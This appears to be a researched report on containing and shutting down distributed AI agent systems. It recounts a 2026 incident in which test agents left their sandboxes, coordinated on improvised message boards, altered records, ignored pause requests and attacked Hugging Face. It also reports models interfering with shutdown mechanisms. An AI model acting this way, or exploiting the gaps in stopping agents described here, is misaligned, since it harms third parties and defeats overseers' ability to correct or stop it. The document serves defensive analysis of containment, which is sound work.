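| Response | Assumed cost of the response | Assumed share of the damage it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | £0 | 0% |
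| Pause one agent | £2,000 | 80% |
| Shut everything down | £50,000 | 95% |

The expected cost of a response is its own cost plus 0.02 × (the share of the damage it doesn't prevent) × *D*, where *D* is the damage a real incident would do. If *D* is £1 million, the expected cost of pausing one agent is £2,000 + 0.02 × 0.2 × £1,000,000, or £6,000.

| Damage if the alarm is real | Ignore | Pause one agent | Shut everything down |
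|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £2,000 | £2,400 | £50,100 |
| £1 million | £20,000 | £6,000 | £51,000 |
| £10 million | £200,000 | £42,000 | £60,000 |
| £100 million | £2,000,000 | £402,000 | £150,000 |

With these numbers, the objectors are right that doing nothing is cheapest for small incidents and that a complete shutdown is usually excessive. But pausing one agent is best for damage between £125,000 and £16 million, and a complete shutdown is best above that.

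Better preparation would make shutting everything down the best response at lower levels of damage. If a tested substitute reduced the cost of a shutdown from £50,000 to £10,000, the threshold would be about £2.7 million. If the second check raised the chance that an alarm was real to 15 per cent, the threshold would fall to about £2.1 million even without a substitute.

The calculation counts a lost pound the same whoever loses it. A firm that ignored its suppliers' losses would stop its agents too rarely, and an official who bore none of the cost of a shutdown might order one too often. The calculation also leaves out abuse of power and any harm to the AI systems, because nobody has a sensible figure for either.

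The same reasoning gives much weaker support to the global measures. Suppose governments were half sure that an AI was about to cause a disaster, and a global internet shutdown had a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. The shutdown would prevent a disaster one time in twenty, so it would be justified only if the disaster were more than twenty times as bad as the shutdown. Human extinction would be that bad but a severe financial crash would not, and the people deciding might have only hours to work out which they were facing.

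## Do isolated components reconnect, and what do they gain by it?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes contacted each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The incident is the best evidence so far that isolated components can link up without human help, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often they would. It also doesn't establish how much agents gain by joining together, which other researchers have measured on more ordinary tasks.

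### The incident at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access, but they all installed software from one internal service.

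| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and at about this time an OpenAI team sees some of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the service, and staff replace it, which erases the messages |
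| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent of them used the board. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as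 the attack accelerated took part in it.

An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June, on-call staff traced an alert to an improvised board and decided the evaluation could continue. But the people leading the response in July did not know about the board or what it meant. They erased it only because they were repairing the service it ran on.

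Nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, a large number of the agents ended at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alert came six days later, when agents were already inside its research systems. OpenAI began to stop the evaluation more than three weeks after the alert in June.

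### How agents took up one another's goals

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained like that. They attacked Hugging Face to look for data that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

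Most agents had the same goal before they met because they were taking the same test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the group. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

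The messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent hesitated because it recognised that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent, with no more authority than the first, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, sometimes after considerable pressure.

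Agents could also restrain one another. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. A few agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting people, and none where it did.

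These agents were far from acting as one, and they overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) would predict much of this. It compares groups of agents to networks of ordinary computers, which also have problems when the computers hold conflicting records or wait for a slow one.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and openly reported the limits of their investigation. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, so they did not cover the training runs in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They could not question the main model involved, and they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

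Their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, and about 7 per cent contained records that agents had altered. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because they could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' goals is probably less reliable.

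OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

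### Whether the components reunited

Most of the agents had never been connected before, so their meeting was not strictly reintegration, but two events came closer to it. In one, an agent that was running out of its computing allowance passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. In the other, on 19 July, agents in a separate run, built on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. In both cases, one agent continued work that another had begun, as would happen if the office's orchestrator failed and a replacement read its plan from the memory store.

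The channel also returned quickly. The investigators' earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some agents were communicating again by 17:00 the next day. That evening another agent, unaware of the first board, set up the one that became the main channel. No person helped set up either board.

But the second meeting was linked to the first. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the channel ran on a model trained while the original board existed. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it thinks the habit of looking for partners carried over to settings without the tool. Replacing the service erased the messages but left the habit in the weights, and agents could still find a way to leave messages for one another on the new service. In this report's terms, OpenAI relaxed containment before neutralising the threat.

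Three other conditions helped the agents to join. The tasks were the first. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. That is 22 per cent of the test, yet these tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board:

- The unsolved tasks account for 93 ÷ 198, or about 0.47 per cent of the discussion each.
- The other 700 tasks account for 7 ÷ 700, or 0.01 per cent each.

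An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up. This fits OpenAI's view that agents looked for help when stuck.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one model, which OpenAI had built to be persistent and to cooperate. Drexler would expect collusion to be easiest among components this similar. OpenAI did not run its usual monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In another of its tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness from its public products. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards in both cases, and it got these results after it knew what to look for.

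OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may well be rare, but it was made up of ordinary parts. The first note, in May, came from an agent that could not get a protein database file it needed. Firms commonly run many copies of one model, and the office's four agents share a memory store that would make a much better message board than the one the agents used at OpenAI. The incident shows that isolated agents can find each other quickly when they are stuck, similar and connected to the same service. It is weak evidence that they would do so in a well-monitored system, or when their tasks were possible.

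A communication channel alone may not produce close cooperation. Agents could talk openly on Moltbook, a social network for agents that appeared in 2026, but researchers who studied it found much of the interaction shallow. The agents taking ExploitGym had more to gain from one another because they faced the same obstacle and could test each other's suggestions. However, agents on a social network also follow their owners' instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared task. Researchers could isolate it by giving half the agents on such a network a common problem and comparing how often each half divides up work.

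### An experiment on reconnection

OpenAI or another developer could test OpenAI's explanation by placing groups of agents in a closed environment and varying four conditions: whether the tasks are solvable, whether the agents share a model, whether developers trained that model to collaborate, and whether the agents can all write to one service. That gives 16 combinations. If agents made contact only when their tasks were impossible, the result would strongly support OpenAI's explanation. If they also made contact on solvable tasks, everyday systems would need much stronger isolation.

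The researchers should count groups rather than agents, because one agent's note can draw in hundreds of others. If the true rate of contact were 1 per cent, the chance that none of 300 groups made contact would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none did, the researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was lower. Testing every combination this thoroughly would take 4,800 groups, which would be expensive, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its own evaluation.

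A second stage would test reintegration. The researchers would stop the groups that had made contact, erase their messages and start again with two versions of the model, one trained before the channel existed and one trained while agents were using it. The main cause would be a habit trained into the weights if only the second version rebuilt the channel quickly, or the shared service if both versions did.

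### Five ways to organise the work

If components reconnect, the danger depends on what they can do together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

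| Design | How the agents communicate | Overhead compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not at all | 0% |
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program puts the results together | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent discusses the task with every other | 263% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 285% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs them, but some also talk directly | 515% |

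The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common business activities | +6% | −11% |
| Using a command line | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9 per cent for one agent to 63.1 per cent for a centralised team. On planning, it fell from 56.8 per cent for one agent to 17.0 per cent for a team of independent agents.

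Financial analysis, such as the office's supplier reports, divides easily because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. Planning in Minecraft mostly has to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. The third agent did all the useful work, since the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

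Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern lasts, teams will lose their advantage on each task as individual models improve, and patchwork AGI will have an advantage only on tasks that are still hard for one agent. The statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, although it picked the best design for 87 per cent of the configurations held back to test it. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, so each task moves a score by five percentage points. The models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also weaker than those in use now.

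### A team or a larger budget

A team of five agents usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, so the extra calls may explain a higher score. With the same number of calls, the single agent could try the question several times and give its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. One of them allows a particularly clear comparison, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

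| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Five agents debate over two rounds | 71.5% |
| Five separate attempts and a majority vote, with no debate | 74.7% |

Discussion made the group less accurate than a vote using only the answers that the five agents gave before they started talking, even though the debate appears to add 4.5 percentage points. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than a single agent with repeated attempts or a matched budget. In eight of the nine, the average team score was below the single agent's.

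Other experiments in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal amounts of written reasoning on questions that need several facts. Single agents matched or beat five kinds of team, unless something reduced their ability to use the information in their prompts. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that the team led by 1.5 points with an equal number of model calls, a difference well within the range of chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent. The agents in Anthropic's research system used so many tokens that its lead could be due to the extra tokens rather than teamwork.

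Communication takes more tokens as a group grows, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If the question and the answer are equally long, *r* is 0.5. Two rounds among five agents then use as many tokens as 20 attempts, and two rounds among twenty agents use as many as 230. An orchestrator avoids some of this reading by deciding which agents need to read what. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and that in larger teams the extra coordination outweighed the savings.

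### When messages can add information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent starts with the same information, their messages cannot add any information about the right answer beyond what they already had. Discussion may still help them think, but so would the same amount of extra thinking by one agent.

For example, three agents might each see one fair coin toss and be asked whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two of the results give no clue to the answer, but all three determine it. A monitor that examined each agent and then each pair would find no information about the answer, even though the three agents together have it.

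Agents that each hold part of the evidence can combine it only if they share it and understand what it means. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a freely available model by giving each agent part of the evidence for a four-choice question. The debating agents did worse than random guessing and worse than control agents whose messages did not match the question. This is thin evidence because it covers one model and one kind of test, but it suggests that components with complementary knowledge may fail to combine it even when they can talk freely.

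### How errors spread

Discussion passes on mistakes as well as corrections. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability 0.3, and an agent with the right answer switches to the wrong one with probability 0.1. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, accuracy then moves towards 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, wherever it starts:

| Accuracy before discussion | After one round | After many rounds |
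|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 75% |

In the model, weak groups improve and strong ones get worse. This may be part of the reason Kim and colleagues saw teams lose their value once a single agent was fairly good. The model leaves out that real agents are also influenced by how many others disagree with them.

Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues infer from records of what the agents did. They do not measure how much more often teams fail. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so if a single agent failed 40 per cent of its tasks, a team would fail 44 to 52 per cent.

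Designs that check the agents' work before combining it do better on both measures. The office's orchestrator could do this by comparing the code runner's trends with the original filings.

Agents that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small trial run to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more would help. If the errors of *N* agents have a correlation of ρ, a standard statistical formula puts their votes at about *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, five agents are equivalent to 2.8 independent agents, and 700 are equivalent to slightly less than the limit of five.

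### Why the agents in July gained so much

The agents at OpenAI seem to contradict these results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is a judgement, since nobody tested a single agent with the group's combined budget.

One explanation is that the agents were searching rather than voting. When 700 agents vote on a question, similar errors make most of the votes redundant, but a search needs only one success if the other agents can recognise it. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making some useful discovery, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of the 700 makes it is 99.9 per cent, and a channel lets that agent share it with all the others. Without a channel, only about seven agents would have it. Similar agents would search many of the same places,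 so the true gain would be smaller. The agents at OpenAI did share discoveries in this way, and one agent's discovery on 11 July brought hundreds of others into the attack.

They also shared their computing allowances. Studies that match budgets test whether a team uses the same resources better than one agent does. That comparison helps the office decide what to buy, but it can mislead someone trying to contain agents. Suppose the office limits each of its four agents to £5 of computing a day, and an unapproved task would cost £20. No agent can do it alone, but four agents that find a channel can divide it between them. If one agent with £20 could have done the task equally well, a study with matched budgets would find no benefit from teamwork, even though the office's limit had failed.

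An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same tasks to four arrangements of one model:

| Arrangement | Total budget | Can the agents communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| A. One agent | 1 share | No |
| B. Twenty agents | 20 shares | No |
| C. Twenty agents | 20 shares | Yes |
| D. One agent | 20 shares | No |

The difference between C and B measures the value of communication. The difference between C and D shows whether a group can do anything that a larger budget could not. For an operator who has limited each agent separately, the relevant comparison is between C and A. The researchers would run every arrangement twice. In the first run, each agent would have all the information. In the second, the information would be divided among the agents in the arrangements that have twenty. The tasks would include both questions with one answer and searches in which a single success is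 enough. To provide evidence about danger, some of the searches should be for a forbidden outcome, in a closed environment where reaching it does no harm.

If C beat D by a wide margin on many kinds of task, that would strongly support Tomašev and colleagues' idea that a network can have abilities none of its members has. If C beat A but not D, joining would mostly be a way of pooling resources. An operator could then reduce the danger considerably by limiting the total resources the agents use, provided the operator knew which agents to count.

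## Can a system spread over many machines be stopped for good?

An operator who knows which agents to count still has to stop them. If an agent ran entirely on one machine, someone could unplug it. The office's system also depends on the provider's servers and the translation firm's agents, and each firm can stop only its own part.

Much of the difficulty arises because the model is separate from the program around it. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so staff can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. But the program may keep running after the model is stopped, and the model may keep responding to other programs after this one is stopped.

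### Six places to stop an agent

Perez identifies at least six sites where someone can interrupt a running agent. A stop at any one of them is incomplete.

| Site | What a stop achieves | Where it falls short | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model issues no new instructions | The program may still carry out earlier ones | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | The firm using the agent |
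| The program's server | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere | The firm using the agent, or its cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, and so do the tools it has already called | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | The model has no processors to run on | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
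| The power supply | The equipment stops | Logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

Suppose the office's search agent is emailing contracts to an outside address and has 30 emails queued. If the provider suspends the office's account, the model stops writing, but the program still sends the queued emails. If the staff revoke the email credential, those emails fail, but the program may try to send the contracts through a file-sharing service instead. Shutting down the office's server stops both routes unless a recovery program starts a new copy in the cloud. Cutting the office's power has the same weakness and may also damage the log that shows where earlier contracts went.

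The staff could stop this leak by disabling the recovery program, revoking the credentials and shutting down the server. They wouldn't need the provider to switch off its own servers, which would cut off all its other customers. A small system with one owner is fairly easy to stop, as long as the staff act at several sites and know what is running at each.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another site, which Perez adds to the list: the channel the agents used to communicate. Closing it stops them from sharing discoveries and dividing up work, but each agent can still keep working alone. They may also open a new channel, as the agents at OpenAI did about a day after evaluations resumed. Whoever runs the shared service can close the channel, but may not know that agents are using the service to communicate. In the office, the staff could close the obvious channel by making the memory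 store read-only.

Stopping an agent can't undo what it has already done, such as placing an order or sending a message. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final, by holding a payment before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. If the office held outgoing emails for ten minutes and noticed the leak after six, it could cancel all of them. With a five-minute hold, the emails from the first minute would already have gone out. Delays are a nuisance and can be dangerous in an emergency, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

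### What makes a system hard to unplug

The same system becomes harder to stop as it spreads and as people come to depend on it, which Gruetzemacher calls entrenchment. He combines entrenchment with capability when a system is working against people, and with speed when the trouble is accidental.

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, limited capability | A system that resists control but is easy to contain | Many simple agents that copy themselves across devices |
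| Adversarial, high capability | A system that has just escaped and still depends on a few machines | A power-seeking system embedded in infrastructure |
| Accidental, slow | Weakened oversight with an easy way back | Growing dependence over years, as people lose skills |
| Accidental, fast | A chain of failures, like a sudden market crash | Self-reinforcing behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |

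The table suggests that timing may matter more than force. A capable system that has just escaped still relies on computers that people can identify, so there may be a short period in which an ordinary shutdown works. The agents in the top right cell are much less sophisticated, but finding every copy could take far longer. Most of these cases are hypothetical.

People can also make a system hard to shut down by depending on it, even if it obeys every stop command. If the office dismissed everyone who knew how to compile supplier reports, its managers might be unwilling to stop the agents that do that work.

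A system is also harder to stop when its machines have many owners. Perez cites Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names had to work together to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Stopping a network of agents that used services from dozens of firms could require similar voluntary cooperation, and a capable agent might change its behaviour while the firms were still organising.

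### Containment, then threat neutralisation, then recovery

When regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible, Gruetzemacher proposes containing the threat, neutralising it, and then having people repair the damage and restore services.

He divides incidents into three classes according to how much critical infrastructure people would have to restrict:

| Class | Scale of containment | Responses to an accident | Responses to an adversary |
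|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and limits on speed | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency orders from regulators and division of national networks | Shutdown of computing clusters and disruption of networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

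The attack on Hugging Face would be Class 0 at most, because the companies involved did not need anyone to restrict wider infrastructure. Gruetzemacher thinks the step from one data centre to many would probably be abrupt, since a system that had spread beyond one would be unlikely to be in just two or three.

He suggests moving to a higher class when the incident threatens about as much damage as that class of containment would cause. For example, if shutting down a cloud region would cost £500 million, the incident should threaten at least that much. This rule needs adjusting for uncertainty. If officials thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the danger was real, the threatened damage would have to be about £5 billion.

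#### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

The circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents should fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if the breaker fails. Perez describes a similar arrangement in chemical plants, where a loss of power or signal commonly moves the process towards a safe state. A fail-safe breaker will sometimes stop a healthy system, but without this design the breaker could fail and leave the system unprotected without anyone noticing.

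The breaker can also be a target. In 2017, investigators found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. Engineers therefore have to protect a breaker from the agents it controls as well as from outside attackers.

Against an adversary, people would escalate from isolating one system to disrupting networks and, in the worst case, cutting off power. More senior officials would authorise each successive step, which would stay in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm could shut down power or water for millions of people. He allows a possible exception if people might lose the ability to act at all.

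#### Noticing the incident

People have to notice an incident and decide how serious it is before they can respond. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and acknowledges that it doesn't cover how to tell an accident from an adversary. He argues that a response should work even if detection is poor. That seems optimistic, because an automatic breaker needs something to measure and an escalating response needs someone to authorise it.

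The RAND study by Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. OpenAI's decision to continue its evaluation after the June alert shows why such thresholds matter. A useful threshold would specify both the event and the person to call. For example, the office could make it a rule to pause both agents and alert the head of security after any contact between agents in separate compartments.

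Perez describes agents that drift beyond their task through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps, with no single alarming event. In a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, a monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, which could be enough for an automatic pause but not for a manager who is busy elsewhere.

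#### Why lifting containment early restores the danger

Containment leaves the cause in place, so lifting it early brings the danger back. Even a nearly complete clean-up may not help for long. Suppose 1,000 copies of a harmful agent are running, and their number doubles every day when nothing restricts them. If people contain the agents, remove 99 per cent of the copies and then lift the restrictions, the ten remaining copies will grow back to 1,000 in less than a week. If only one copy remains, it will take about ten days.

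Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a limited "safe mode" after an accident while people check that the problem is gone. An adversary could mislead the people searching for it, or persuade someone to let it out. Gruetzemacher thinks a tool AI like the one Vermeer considered would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because the tool could not immediately cut off the infrastructure the adversary depends on.

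The surest method would be to leave some restrictions in place permanently or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would accept the expense unless the damage was already close to existential. People could start recovering while the system was contained but not stopped for good, though they would have to do without the equipment that remained switched off.

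He would judge recovery by its speed and by whether it left people able to govern themselves and change course. If a government restored the power supply by giving one company permanent control of it, for example, the next incident might be harder to manage.

### A safe shutdown of the office system

In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent. Perez describes how trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Stopping a software system abruptly can similarly leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already in transit.

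Suppose the false instruction is back in the office's memory store, and an employee sees the search agent sending out contracts. The code runner has taken £4,000 from one ledger but not yet added it to another. The orchestrator has created a subagent to watch a share price, and the translation firm is working on a filing. The employee immediately blocks the search agent's outgoing connection, because every minute could cost the office another contract. The staff then shut everything down in this order:

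1. Freeze new delegation. They stop the orchestrator from assigning work or creating agents, and switch off scheduled jobs and the recovery program.
2. List the running processes. They record each process, its credentials and the services it has called, including the share-price subagent and the translation job.
3. Revoke credentials. The agents lose access to the accounts, the search service, the email system and the model.
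4. Close the channels. The staff make the memory store read-only, disconnect the agents and pause every process. They ask the translation firm to cancel its job and confirm that it has stopped.
5. Finish or reverse open actions. An accountant uses her own login to put the £4,000 back, and a colleague deletes the emails still waiting to go.
6. Preserve records. The staff copy the logs, the memory store and the paused processes' working state to a place no agent can change. They then end the processes.
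7. Check for remaining copies. They search for other running agents, and for the false instruction in summaries, backups and other stores. They remove it everywhere except from the protected evidence.
8. Restart under test. The agents first work on old reports with copied accounts and no outside connection. The staff restore access one credential at a time.

Swapping two steps can undo the work or destroy the information that the next step needs:

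| Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Listing processes before freezing delegation | If the orchestrator creates an agent every 30 seconds and the list takes five minutes, the list may miss ten agents |
| Reversing open actions before revoking credentials | The accountant puts the £4,000 back, and the code runner takes it out again |
| Checking for copies before closing channels | An agent writes the instruction to a store that the staff have already searched |
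| Restarting before checking for copies | The search agent reads the instruction and starts sending contracts again |

The same thing can go wrong within a step if the staff end the processes before copying their working state. The staff would lose the orchestrator's current plan, and perhaps the only record of a task it had given to another firm.

The order would not suit every system. If the code runner controlled an industrial furnace, revoking its credentials halfway through a task might leave the burner on. The operators would need a separate control to cool the furnace before they disconnected the agent. They should plan and test this control before an emergency.

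Checking for copies is the hardest step to finish. Suppose the instruction is in 50 places, and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding any particular copy. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

| Searches | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| One | 99.5% |
| Two | 39% |
| Three | 5% |

Three searches with the same tool would not be independent. If the tool can't read backup files, it will miss a copy there every time. The staff should therefore search with different methods. They should also keep watching the revoked credentials, since an attempt to use one would reveal a process they had missed.

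### Stops that work outside the agent

Guidance from a 2026 meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore defines interruptibility to include operators' ability to pause, stop or redirect an agent and to reverse its actions. The guidance places these controls outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent has no way to tamper with them.

Experiments support that design. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which should have more authority than a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. In Google DeepMind's tests, clearer instructions made resistance less likely. Because wording affects the results this much, a shutdown mechanism needs to work without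 the model's cooperation.

The Singapore guidance recommends a range of responses, so that operators don't have to choose between doing nothing and ending all the work. They might slow an agent's use of tools, then pause the agent, isolate it or shut it down. In the office, staff could redirect the search agent to a different supplier while the code runner finished its calculations. Each firm that deploys agents would set its own limits according to the risk.

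Whoever controls the environment where an agent runs would also be responsible for reversing its effects there. The guidance encourages developers to save earlier versions of an agent's memory, so staff can restore one from before the trouble began. This would help with the office's ledgers and memory store, but it wouldn't undo the disclosure of a contract that a competitor had already read.

The guidance does not yet cover how to retire an agent safely. It leaves for future work how to revoke credentials, end subagents and background tasks, and preserve evidence. Most steps in the office's sequence are ordinary security practice, but there is no agreed procedure for applying them to a large group of agents.

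### Off-switches in AI chips

Stopping a program is of limited use if someone can start it again on other machines. Some researchers would therefore put controls in the specialised chips that run large models. Perez observes that a chip would then stop unless someone renewed its authorisation, which would reverse the usual default.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed doing this through firmware, the basic software built into a device. A chip would work only if it had an unused licence from a regulator. The scheme might work on existing chips within a year if they could check their own firmware, block older versions of it, and store information securely. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had these features. Attacks were possible but might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

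Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger design for the next generation of chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would do the following:

1. It generates a random number that is different each time.
2. The licensing authority issues a licence for that number and signs it with a secret key.
3. The block uses a matching public key to check the signature. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
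4. If no valid, up-to-date licence arrives, the block prevents essential operations on the chip.

This design favours the defender because an attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weak point. If an attacker had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of defeating each of 10,000 blocks, the chance of defeating them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. But a flaw common to all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, could let an attacker defeat them together.

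The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that is less than 0.5 per cent.

How fast the switch worked would depend on how long each licence lasted. If an authority refused to renew a 30-day licence, the chip would keep running for 15 days on average, which is too slow to stop an attack that takes three days. A one-day licence would reduce the average wait to 12 hours, but a fault at the licensing authority could then stop harmless chips within a day. Chip licences therefore seem better suited to preventing unauthorised use over weeks or months than to stopping an incident already under way.

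The office's agents share the provider's chips with many other customers, so switching off a chip would also interrupt those customers' work. Older chips without security blocks would keep running, and a small model might not need specialised chips at all. Petrie also points to designs in which several parties would have to agree before a chip could operate, which would reduce the power of any one authority but could slow renewals.

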